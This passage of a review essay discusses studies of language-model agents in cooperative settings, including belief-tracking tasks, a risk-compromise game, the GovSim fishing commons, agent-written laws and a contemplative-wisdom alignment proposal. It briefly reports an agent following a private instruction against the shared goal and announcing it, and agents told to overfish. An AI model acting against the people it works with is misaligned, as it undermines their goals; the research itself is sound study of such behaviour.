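The hard tasks still show a large gap when both scores use the same measure. The 0.0% adds little information beyond the 5.2%, because an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, on tasks of equal difficulty, will succeed three times in a row on only one task in 8,000.

On the standard tasks, there is no average gap between task completion and accuracy on belief questions, and Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues counted missing attempts by three models as failures, but the pattern is the same without those models. The other four completed an average of 28% of the standard tasks and answered 27% of the belief questions correctly. On the hard tasks, those averages were 5% and 51%.

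The way the team made the hard tasks helps to explain this. An AI agent wrote all the tasks from examples. For the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that leading models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This favours tasks that are hard to carry out, whether or not their belief questions are hard. The belief questions in the hard set seem to be much easier, since the average score more than doubled. So the size of the gap depends heavily on which tasks the tester chooses. The equal scores on standard tasks also don't prove that the models act on everything they know, because the questions and the tasks may not be equally difficult.

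### Is it the partners or the housework?

Low scores for action could also come from difficulties that have nothing to do with other agents, such as finding objects or planning a route. Juneja and colleagues tried to rule this out by first running each task with every agent's secrets revealed to all of them, and keeping only the tasks the agents could complete. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. The agents also had twice as many turns and messages in the real test as in the trial run.

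So the agents could do the housework when they knew everything. But once the secrets were revealed, they no longer had to work out who knew what, search for things, plan with missing information or fit what they knew into a few messages. An agent that models its partners perfectly might still struggle with the last three.

A further control could test whether modelling the partners is the main obstacle. The tester would give each agent a correct list of what its partners know and need to find out, but keep the facts private. Agent 0 would learn that agent 2 needs to know which cabinet to use, but would still have to decide to tell it. If success rose sharply, modelling the partners was probably the main obstacle; if it stayed low, the difficulty would lie in planning or communication. Saxena and colleagues used a similar approach when they gave models a correct table of mental states before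 asking questions about those states.

Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems with tracking or sharing knowledge. The picture-frame task fits this description, though agent 0 may have known that its partners lacked the information and put off telling them. The attribution is less convincing for eight of the 40, in which an agent did a physical job but never made sure that the partner who needed to know about it found out. For example, one agent opened a fridge as required without telling anyone. But the action score depends only on the physical state of the house, so this silence can't have caused a failure by itself.

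In another case, the shared goal was to leave a fridge open, but one agent also had a private goal of leaving it closed. It told the others it would close the fridge, then did so. Juneja and colleagues see this as a failure to foresee how the others would respond. It may equally be a difference in values, since the agent chose to follow its private instructions over the shared goal.

EnactToM doesn't isolate the effect of the partner because its tasks differ in many ways. A tester could adapt it by keeping the house and the goal the same but having agent 2 already know the right cabinet in half of the runs, and letting agent 0 know this. In those runs, agent 0 should save its message for something else. An agent that announces the cabinet in both versions may be following a good rule about sharing, but it isn't adjusting to its partner. None of the seven models tested is among the strongest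 of October 2026, so newer ones may do better on the original tasks.

### Meeting a partner halfway

Compromise, unlike sending a piece of information, is a matter of degree. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents decide together how much risk to take, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task in an earlier study.

The agents look for food at one of nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. Each location is worth the square of its number in points, from 1 at location 1 to 81 at location 9. The predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and an attack loses the agent 10 points. Each agent first plays 120 rounds alone and learns from experience how dangerous each location is. It then plays 60 rounds with a partner. Both choose a location privately, and the pair goes to the midpoint,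 rounded up, so choices of 3 and 6 take them to location 5.

The midpoint rule gives an agent a selfish reason to move away from its partner's choice. Suppose the agent wants to end up at location 6 and expects its partner to choose 4. Choosing 6 would take the pair to location 5, but choosing 8 would take them to 6. An agent that moves toward its partner's choice gives up some of its influence over where they go.

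All 800 agents ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. When they played in pairs, both partners moved toward each other on average, as people do. The table shows how many locations each moved, with the more cautious and bolder members identified by how they had played alone:

| | More cautious partner | Bolder partner |
|---|---|---|
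| People | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Agents | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Among people, the bolder partner gave up more ground. Among the agents, the more cautious one did.

The cautious agents may have moved forward partly to earn more points, rather than out of consideration for their partners. Their instructions described the best choice as the one with the highest average payoff and didn't tell them to avoid risk. Alone, these agents chose locations around 3 and earned 7.7 points per round, while the neutral ones went further forward and earned 12.1. Pairs of one cautious and one bold agent earned 15.9 points per member per round. A cautious agent whose bold partner brought it further forward would therefore have seen that it earned more points there, and could have moved forward for that reason alone. Okada and colleagues could test this by showing an agent the same results without mentioning a partner.

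To estimate how much each player took the partner into account, the researchers fitted a model that combines the player's own preference with the location where it expects its partner to go. A weight of 1 on the partner's expected location means following the partner completely, 0 means ignoring the partner, and a negative weight means choosing to cancel out the partner's influence. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. The weight was zero or negative for 42% of agents, compared with 22% of people. In pairs of bold and neutral agents, where there was a real difference to settle, the average was 0.00.

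### Responding from round to round

Okada and colleagues also estimated how a player's choice changed from one round to the next, depending on how far apart the partners had been and what the partner had just done. When people were four locations ahead of their partner, the distance alone made them move back by about 1.5 locations in the next round. Agents moved back by about 0.3 locations.

The other part of the estimate measures reciprocity. If a cautious partner takes a step forward, a bolder player can respond by taking a step back. People responded to each step by moving about 0.15 of a step in the opposite direction. The estimate for agents was 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. So the agents ended up closer together without showing the reciprocal adjustment that brings people closer.

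This doesn't prove that an agent ignored its partner. It could have worked out a fair compromise at the start and stuck to it, leaving few later movements to measure. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have made the agents more predictable than people, so there was less to respond to. It would help to use a scripted partner that gradually moves toward the agent in half of the games and stays where it is in the other half. An agent that reciprocates should give more ground when the partner moves toward it.

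After each round, the players also said how much of the credit or blame they deserved. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for attacks, though the agents' bias was less than half as large. The agents' answers did reflect what had happened, since they took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner. But these answers barely predicted how an agent would behave. People who gave more weight to their partner showed less of the self-serving bias, with a correlation of −0.25, compared with −0.15 in agents. When the team adjusted for the distance between the partners, the correlations weakened to −0.13 in people and −0.04 in agents, so the link is weak even in people.

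The agents divided responsibility equally in 74% of rounds, which makes any link harder to find. They also had to answer every question without first writing out any reasoning, and written reasoning improved the match between beliefs and actions in Okcu and colleagues' maze. A model that could think before answering might judge its own part in the outcome more carefully and respond more to its partner.

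## Does telling an agent to consider others change what it does?

The simplest way to get an agent to take others into account is to tell it to. Researchers have tried adding a sentence about what happens if everyone acts alike, and adding instructions drawn from Buddhist teaching. Both changed how language models behaved. But the added text may supply what the model would otherwise have had to infer, so better behavior doesn't necessarily mean that the model better represents who depends on whom.

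### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what everyone caught and can discuss it, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. All five agents run the same model and are instructed to earn as much as they can in the long run.

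Piatti and colleagues define the safe harvest as the most the group can catch without reducing next month's stock. If h is the current stock, x the total catch and g the growth factor, it is the largest x for which g(h − x) ≥ h. The fish double, so for a full lake:

2(100 − x) ≥ 100, which gives x ≤ 50.

The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, which comes to 120 tons each over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each for the whole year.

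This is shared-environment dependence, and an agent can gain in the short term by overfishing. If one agent catches 20 tons while the others catch 10 each, 40 tons are left, which double to 80. For the lake to refill, the group can catch only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. The greedy agent gains 10 tons the first month and loses 4 the second, while each of the others just loses 4. A selfish agent still has good reason to hold back, because it loses far more if the lake collapses, so success in GovSim is not evidence that an agent cares about the others.

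The other two versions replace the fish with grass on a shared pasture and clean water in a river, but the arithmetic is the same. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. Of the 16 models in their tables, 11 failed to survive the full year in any run. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But GPT-4-turbo's results show why testing one scenario isn't enough. Its groups survived in all five fishing runs, none of the pasture runs and one of the pollution runs. If the model had understood the dependence in the fishing version, we would expect it to recognise the same dependence when the shared resource was grass instead of fish. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because agents have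 to think about both sheep and grass.

### What if everybody did that?

Moral philosophers have long recommended judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it, a test called universalisation. Piatti and colleagues expected this question to make the long-term consequences of overfishing clearer to the agents, so they added one sentence to each agent's memory.

On average, groups survived four months longer, each agent collected 29 more units of the resource, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. The last two figures are the same result, because efficiency is the amount collected as a share of the possible 120 units per agent, and 29 is about 24% of 120.

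The added sentence stated what would happen if everyone took too much, and contained no question or request. In the fishing version it read, after a few opening words, "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with the safe harvest in place of F. Piatti and colleagues define the safe harvest for the whole group, which would make F 50 tons for a full lake. But the printed prompts for the pasture and the river contain the number 10, which is one agent's share. Of the two numbers, only 10 would help, because five agents who each tried to catch 50 tons would empty the lake.

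The sentence states the result of the calculation, with the division by five already done, so an agent can keep the lake full all year by never catching more than that number.

The results for GPT-4o suggest that this number mattered. In the fishing version, its groups survived every run without the sentence, but fished too cautiously, catching only 71 of the possible 120 tons per agent. With the sentence, they caught 117. The agents probably caught more because they now knew how much they could safely take, since greater consideration for others doesn't explain such a large increase.

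Piatti and colleagues also tested the models separately on calculating the safe harvest. Accuracy on this test accounted for 76% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. The sentence therefore supplied a calculation that many of the weaker models couldn't do themselves. The correlation doesn't prove that poor arithmetic caused the collapses, since stronger models tend to be better at many things.

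The number was not always enough, either. With the sentence, Llama-3-70B went from never surviving to always surviving in the fishing and pollution versions, but it still ruined the pasture in the first month of every run. This may be partly because the pasture prompt was worded more confusingly.

### The same lake again

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per setup. Without the sentence, each model that both teams tested passed or failed as it had before. Adding the sentence again helped several of the weaker models, including GPT-3.5, which survived all twelve months instead of one.

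The sentence's effect is clearest in GPT-4o-mini, which was not in the original study. Without the sentence, every agent ended up with exactly 20 tons, as if the five had divided the whole lake equally and left nothing to breed. With it, every agent ended up with exactly 120 tons, or 10 a month. The agents already shared fairly, but they seem to have missed that half the fish had to stay in the lake, and the sentence gave them a number that took this into account.

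Curvo and colleagues also invented a version in which housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes their home unlivable. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the lake. Eleven models played both versions without the added sentence. Three survived every run at the lake, and eight survived every run in the house. The team suggests that the models may work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that their training data may have taught them to take turns with chores. Another possible reason is that taking too much ruins the lake, while cleaning too much does little harm. None of these explanations requires the agents to represent their interdependence better in the house than at the lake.

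In another experiment, one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four agents running DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. It overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after talking to the others, and the group survived the year in all three runs. In the published example, a DeepSeek agent warns the GPT-4o-mini agent what would happen if everyone increased their catch, and proposes a limit of 10 tons each. Like the researchers' sentence, this message contains both a reason and the right number. Talking didn't always prevent collapse. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

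### Agents that write their own rules

A group that can talk could also agree on its own limits and enforce them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested this with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent in the new version needs 7 tons of fish per round. If its catch and savings don't cover this, it starves and leaves the game for good. After each round, the agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software checks each proposal and shows its predicted effects to the agents, who then vote. Laws that pass stay in force and can limit catches, move savings around or expel a member.

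When fish were plentiful, the ability to make laws raised the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) to 75.0% (30 of 40). The difference is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Rehm calls this measure intact-community survival, but a group that has expelled someone still counts as intact.

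The advantage disappeared in a version where the lake could no longer feed everyone. The lake's capacity gradually shrinks to 56 tons, so the safe harvest falls to 28 tons, enough for only four agents. None of the groups without laws avoided starvation, and only 1 in 40 groups with laws did.

The agents often saw that expelling a member would reduce demand on the lake. They frequently proposed laws to do so at all levels of scarcity, but such a law passed only 1.6% of the time when the preview named the victim. To find out why, Rehm had them vote on different versions of a single law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. Showing voters the full program didn't close this gap. Most of them described the removal in their own words, so the gap is hard to explain as ignorance of what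 the law would do.

Under fatal scarcity, letting the agents reason at greater length raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did giving the group 100 units of savings at the start. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had reduced their membership. With savings to share, the agents could look after everyone, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

### From interdependence to care

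Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) make a much more ambitious proposal in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. Drawing on Buddhist thought, they suggest that an AI that understands interdependence "will naturally prioritize the well-being of all agents", because it would see their well-being as continuous with its own and necessary for its own goals. The researchers expect rules imposed from outside to fail once an AI becomes clever enough to get around them, so they would rather good conduct came from how the AI understands the world.

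Their proposal combines four principles:

- Mindfulness: the AI monitors its own thinking and notices when it starts to develop a harmful aim.
- Emptiness: it treats all its goals and beliefs as provisional, because nothing has a fixed essence and everything arises in dependence on other things.
- Non-duality: it stops treating the boundary between itself and others as fundamental, and so regards their suffering as its own.
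- Boundless care: it actively tries to reduce suffering, whoever is suffering.

It is hard to get from the fact that beings depend on one another to the conclusion that an AI should care about all of them. An AI that needs others has a practical reason to look after them, but only while it needs them, as with the selfish agent and the copier. For example, the fishers in GovSim depend on the fish, and a fisher who fully understands this will still catch half of them and leave the rest to breed.

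Laukkonen and colleagues add that an AI could learn that harmonious collaboration is ultimately the most successful strategy. In the machine game, collaboration isn't the most successful strategy for a selfish agent facing the always-light partner.

The claim that others' well-being is continuous with the AI's own is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the AI needs. But seeing a group as one whole doesn't settle how to treat its members. Someone might view Rehm's five fishers as one community and conclude that it should expel one of them to save the rest. They can know from the fishers' dependence on the lake that it can feed only four, and still not know whether anyone should go, or who. The principle of emptiness also creates a problem, because an AI that treats every goal as provisional would have to treat the goal of reducing suffering as provisional too.

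The argument also needs the premise that the well-being of others matters in itself. Without it, the AI could know about the dependence and not care. Laukkonen and colleagues largely accept this. They warn of "cold wisdom", in which someone grasps emptiness or non-duality without becoming compassionate. They say these two principles may not be enough to make an AI benevolent, so they add boundless care.

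The proposal's mathematical sketch explicitly adds care to understanding. A setting, γ_w, controls how much the AI's model relies on signals of other beings' distress. A high setting makes the AI more sensitive to distress, but the AI also has to treat distress as something to reduce. Designers have to provide both, much as someone had to choose the weight w that an agent in the machine game puts on its partner's points. Including care makes the proposal more plausible, but kindness then no longer follows naturally from understanding.

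Laukkonen and colleagues also cite research that associates meditation with greater compassion in people. They acknowledge that little direct evidence shows people becoming kinder after an experience of non-duality, and that a sinister guru could misuse such insights. They respond that designers could build the insights into an AI's model of the world, so that nobody would have to enforce them. But if a person can have these insights and still have bad aims, building them into an AI won't by itself rule out bad aims.

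They also consider the objection that a machine without consciousness couldn't really understand emptiness or non-duality. They reply that flexible beliefs and a model of how the AI relates to others could make it safer even if it experiences nothing. This defence of the engineering is reasonable, and researchers can test it by observing how such an AI behaves.

### The pilot with GPT-4o

Laukkonen and colleagues ran a first test by adding contemplative instructions to prompts for GPT-4o. They used 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that checks how AI systems respond to requests involving dangers such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual exploitation. They compared seven conditions:

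- the request with nothing added;
- the request with instructions on emptiness, non-duality, mindfulness or boundless care (four separate conditions);
- a two-stage version of emptiness, in which the model first reflected on its assumptions and on possible harms, then answered;
- a combination of all four principles.

A language model then scored the answers on seven criteria. Most of the contemplative conditions did significantly better than the plain request (p < 0.05), and the combination scored consistently well across types of danger. A later version of the paper reports the improvement as 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect by convention.

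It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the contemplative ideas. The non-duality prompt also included an instruction to consider how the answer would affect everyone's well-being, and the boundless-care prompt included one to make relieving suffering a priority. The plain request contained no advice. A fairer comparison would include an ordinary instruction of similar length, such as one to think about possible harms before answering. If that worked equally well, the gain would be due to a reminder to be careful.

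A higher safety score would be useful whatever caused it, but it is weak evidence of whether a model represents interdependence. A model can refuse a dangerous request just by recognising its type, without working out how another party will respond or how much use a shared resource can sustain. Laukkonen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks mainly measure outward behaviour, and they call for new tests of whether an AI recognises interdependent interests. They describe the pilot as a test of added instructions, while their long-term aim is to make the principles part of the AI itself.

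The later version also reports that, in a prisoner's dilemma experiment, contemplative prompting increased both cooperation and the players' joint reward by more than seven standard deviations. A modest change in behaviour can produce a figure this large if the agent acts almost identically in every run, because the standard deviation is then tiny. For example, a rise in cooperation from 50% to 64% is seven standard deviations if the standard deviation is two percentage points.

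Joint reward is also a poor measure of whether an agent understands its partner. In the machine game, the two players' points in a single round add up as follows:

| | Partner goes light | Partner goes heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes light | 6 | 5 |
| Agent goes heavy | 5 | 2 |

Going light gives the higher joint reward whatever the partner does, so an agent that obeys an instruction to be kind can raise that reward without knowing anything about its partner.

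Instructions can also make agents greedier. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to established groups of GPT-4o agents and told it to make money and not to care whether the fish survived. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. When an agent becomes greedier or kinder because it was told to, the change isn't evidence of new understanding.

### Following a reminder or understanding the case

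One way to test whether an agent understands the dependence or only follows instructions is to give it a reminder that doesn't fit the situation. The agent should ignore the reminder if it understands the dependence, but will follow it if it is only obeying instructions.

The lake is a good place to try this. Suppose software makes the other four fishers catch exactly as much as the agent does each month, and the agent knows this. The agent then doesn't have to guess what the others will do. It also doesn't matter how much the agent cares about them, because all five end up with the same amount. The agent knows how the fish grow, but not when the game will end. The tester varies the growth rule and the number in the reminder:

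| Lake | Limit in the reminder | Agent that understands catches | Agent that follows the reminder catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish double | 10 tons | 10 tons | 10 tons |
| Fish double | 18 tons | 10 tons | 18 tons |
| Fish double | 4 tons | 10 tons | 4 tons |
| Fish triple | 10 tons | 13 tons | 10 tons |
| Someone refills the lake every month | 10 tons | 20 tons | 10 tons |

Piatti and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the first row, where both agents do the same thing. In the second row, the obedient agent and its partners catch 90 tons in the first month and have only 20 tons to fish from the next month. In the fourth row, the safe harvest is 66 tons, so each fisher can take 13 whole tons. In the last row, the reminder is irrelevant because leaving fish in the lake achieves nothing.

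An intelligent agent might still follow a wrong number if it thought whoever wrote the reminder knew something about the lake that it didn't. The tester should therefore tell the agent that the growth rule is exact and that the reminders are sometimes wrong.

Testing the parts of the original sentence separately would also help. One group of agents could get only the number, and another only the question of what would happen if all five did the same. If the number alone worked as well as the full sentence, asking agents to universalise would have added nothing. If the question alone led agents to catch 10 tons, they must have worked out the limit themselves. That would show that they could reason about the dependence when prompted, but not that they would do so unprompted. Reminders about what Mary knows have the same limitation.

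Rehm's study includes something close to a test of irrelevant reminders. The agents voted on a law that would expel one of them, with different notes added to the ballot. Some notes appealed to the voter's self-interest or duty to the community, and others gave information about the removal. Rehm compared five of these notes when the law would expel the voter. Approval varied by less than 9 percentage points across the five notes when fish were plentiful and nobody needed to leave, but by nearly 90 points under fatal scarcity.

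This is some evidence that the agents took the state of the lake into account and didn't just obey the notes. But when leaving could help the group, a single sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The agents may have understood when a sacrifice would be useful, but their willingness to make it depended largely on the prompt.

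## Can a group be interdependent when no member models it?

A group can be interdependent even when no member models the interdependence. Suppose the shared machine jams whenever one agent goes light and the other goes heavy, and each agent chooses by tossing a coin. Each agent's work depends on what the other does, but neither has a model of the other or of the machine. This is a problem for tests of whole groups, such as the fishing experiments, because signs of interdependence in the group may not come from anything its members know.

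### Information that no source gives alone

People often describe a successful group as more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should back up such claims with partial information decomposition. This method splits the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds. Two fair coins, A and B, can illustrate them:

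- Unique information comes from only one source. If the target is whatever coin A shows, coin A gives all the information and coin B gives none.
- Redundant information comes from each source separately. If someone glues the coins together so that they always match, and the target is what they show, either coin gives all the information.
- Synergistic information, or synergy, comes only from the sources together. If the target is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, nobody can work it out from one coin.

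The unit is the bit, which is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let I(A; Y) be the number of bits that source A gives about target Y, and let U, R and S stand for unique, redundant and synergistic information. Then:

- I(A; Y) = U(A) + R
- I(B; Y) = U(B) + R
- I(A, B; Y) = U(A) + U(B) + R + S

One possible target, Y, is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. If coin A shows heads, coin B is still equally likely to match it or not, so I(A; Y) is 0, and so is I(B; Y). No kind of information can be negative, so U(A), U(B) and R must all be 0. The two coins together determine the target, which contains 1 bit of information, so S is 1. The jamming machine is the same case, with light and heavy use in place of heads and tails.

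Most cases have no unique solution, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Suppose the target is 1 only when both coins show heads. Together the coins then give 0.81 bits of information about the target, and each alone gives 0.31. A common rule sets R to the smaller of the two single amounts, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas work through another method that makes it 0.31. A figure for synergy therefore means little unless the researcher names the method.

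### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know what the others had guessed or how many others there were.

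Correlated choices make this task harder. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 234. If all ten guess 23, the total is 230, and if they all guess 24, it is 240. Agents that always choose alike will alternate between these totals and never reach the target. They can reach it only by guessing differently, for example if six guess 23 and four guess 24. Human groups can do this reliably, with members settling into different roles.

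Riedl gave the agents one of three prompts, and ran 200 groups with each:

- The plain prompt explains the game and tells the agent to guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback has left open.
- The persona prompt adds a short description of a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the persona and adds a secondary approach. The agent should think step by step about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and adapt its own guess to complement the group.

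### What the measures pick up

Riedl sorted the guesses into "low" and "high" to make the calculations manageable, then used several measures. Pair synergy is the information about two agents' next guesses that an observer can get only by considering their current guesses together. Triplet information is how much an observer can learn from three agents' current guesses about the group's next error, the gap between the total and the target.

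A group score compares the whole with its parts. If V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses, the score is

I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up.

Any of these measures can come out above zero by chance, so Riedl compared them with shuffled data. The data form a table with one row per round and one column per agent. One shuffle swaps the guesses within each row, so every round keeps its total but no agent keeps a role. A measure that falls after this shuffle must have depended on who guessed what. The other shuffle rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which tests whether a measure depends on timing.

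The paper's main text says the timing shuffle breaks the alignment between agents, but the appendix says it moves all the agents' guesses together, which would leave each round intact. If the appendix is right, the shuffle can show that one round leads to the next, but not that the agents respond to each other rather than to the feedback they all receive.

### What the prompts changed

The table shows some results for GPT-4.1. A small p-value means the result would be unlikely if the true value were no higher than in the shuffled data.

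| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group score, p-value | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Triplet information, p-value | 0.97 | 0.85 | below 0.001 |

Telling agents to think about others made pair synergy less common and made the group's next error more predictable from what a few members were doing. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair provided almost no further information, which means much of the information was redundant. Riedl concludes that the agents had converged on a shared way of responding to the feedback.

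Riedl also concludes that the theory-of-mind groups developed complementary roles. Agents in these groups differed from one another more consistently than agents in the other groups, but the evidence for synergy between them is less stable across analyses. The theory-of-mind groups were the only ones without significant pair synergy (p = 0.99) when Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple trends over time, but the only ones with it (p = 0.025) when he compared the groups with simple programs that follow the midpoint rule.

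The group score is also hard to interpret. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A test that combined all the groups was highly significant, but a few extreme groups can strongly influence such a test. Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive score does not indicate synergy if the separate guesses predict almost nothing. It then reflects only how predictable the group's error is. This may have happened with the plain prompt. Triplet information was near zero there, and a group that keeps overshooting and undershooting has a predictable error.

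However, GPT-4.1 groups were not significantly more successful with one prompt than another. Riedl found that synergy and redundancy predicted success when both were high, but neither did alone. He also estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt improved success indirectly by raising synergy, but this effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

With other models, success varied more:

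| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate of all four models. Adding the instruction to think about others then lowered it for three of them, though each rate is based on only about 100 groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Consistent differences between agents were not enough for a group to succeed. With the plain prompt, 86% of the Llama-3.1-8B groups had agents that differed consistently, but only 11% of the groups found the target.

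Qwen3's written reasoning suggests why thinking about others might not help. Its agents often got stuck when the feedback seemed to contradict itself. Some had seen that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and kept rereading the instructions instead of concluding that the other agents had changed their guesses. Others considered that possibility but couldn't decide how to respond. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once.

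### Why synergy is not a model

The coin-tossing agents show that a group can have synergy without any member modeling it. Agents that do have a model may show no synergy. Suppose both agents understand the jamming machine and always choose alike to keep it running. The machine then never jams, so the outcome is certain in advance and the synergy about jams falls from 1 bit to 0. A tester who used this synergy as a sign of understanding would rank the coin-tossers above the agents that understand the machine.

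A group can also divide its work well even if no member represents the others. Suppose ten simple programs play the guessing game with a target of 234, and each starts at 25, for a total of 250. Program 1 may change its guess only after rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, program 2 only after rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on, and the rest follow the same pattern. On its turn, a program lowers its guess by one if the total was too high and raises it by one if the total was too low. The total falls by one each round and reaches 234 in round 17, with six programs at 23 and four at 24. Each program contains only a counter and a rule, although whoever wrote the timetable understood how the guesses depend on one another.

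Riedl writes that synergy is a property of how parts relate to the whole, that it also arises in very simple systems, and that it does not imply sophisticated cognition. Riedl and Rosas add that synergy describes behaviour. They recommend testing claims about the mechanism behind it by removing parts of the system or comparing models with different degrees of interaction. They also advise researchers to rule out shared cues, and all ten agents in the guessing game receive the same cue after every round. The advice is sensible, but Riedl co-wrote the later paper, so it is not an independent check on his experiment.

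Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment shows that the theory-of-mind prompt changed how groups behaved. But the prompt also told the agents to take on complementary roles, so the change may reflect compliance more than understanding, as with the sentence about overfishing. It was also the only prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking. A control prompt could ask the agent to think step by step about its own number, without mentioning others.

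The agents' own words are mixed evidence. Riedl quotes several as examples of clear reasoning about others. In one, the agent expects clever partners to guess just below and just above its own number, so that together they will "box in this mystery number". That would make sense if each agent were trying to hit the target by itself, but in this game the guesses are added together. The agent was thinking about its partners but had misunderstood how its result depended on their guesses.

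To find out whether a member models the group, a tester could keep one language model agent and replace the other nine with programs. If the nine never change their guesses, the midpoint rule works. If they all react to the feedback, the agent should make smaller changes, because the others will already be changing the total. The agent can tell the two groups apart from the feedback, since the same guess can be too high in one round and too low in another only if the others have changed their guesses. An agent that plays the same way in both groups isn't taking the others into account.

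### When agents fail together

In the guessing game, agents that think alike get stuck. But in many other tasks, every agent should do the same thing, so correlated choices can look like coordination.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. One agent passed its work to the other, and ordinary software checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a model from the French company Mistral. The second ran the same model, a smaller Mistral model or a Google model. Each pairing did 6,000 tasks:

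| Second agent | Both failed | Only first failed | Only second failed | Both failed, as share of tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (other vendor) | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 79.4% |

When both agents used the same model, at least one failed in 2,418 tasks, and both failed in 2,177 of them. Both failed in 36.3% of all tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The agents had the same result, whether success or failure, in 96% of tasks. Someone who saw only these results could easily conclude that the second agent was adjusting to the first.

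In this arrangement, bad work from the first agent could make the second fail, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked on the same task without seeing one another's output. In one version, two of the three agents always ran Mistral Small. When at least one of those two failed a task, both failed 83–85% of the time. They exchanged no messages, so neither could have been responding to the other.

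The effect of changing the vendor depends on the measure. By the share of joint failures, the pair from different vendors was more alike than the pair of different Mistral models. But Ministral 8B is a weaker model that often failed alone, which lowers the Mistral pair's share. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. This ratio was about 784 for the pair using the same model, 131 for the pair of different Mistral models and 107 for the pair that included the Google model.

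Changing the model thus weakened the link considerably in all three arrangements that the team tested. The further difference between 131 and 107 could be due to chance. Changing vendor clearly changed the odds ratio in only one of the two arrangements without messages. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the vendor doesn't reliably matter once the models differ. A small effect remains possible, since the estimates lean the same way in all three arrangements and the team tried only one substitute from each vendor. The substitutes also differ from Mistral Small in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one.

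The task is another common cause, besides a shared model. Both agents in a pair receive the same task, and a hard one may defeat two unrelated models. Even agents from different vendors that exchanged no messages had an odds ratio of about 18. To test whether the second agent is responding to the first, a tester could replace the first agent's message with one from a different task and leave everything else unchanged. If the second agent's behaviour stays the same, their agreement comes from what they share.

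### Counting who builds on whom

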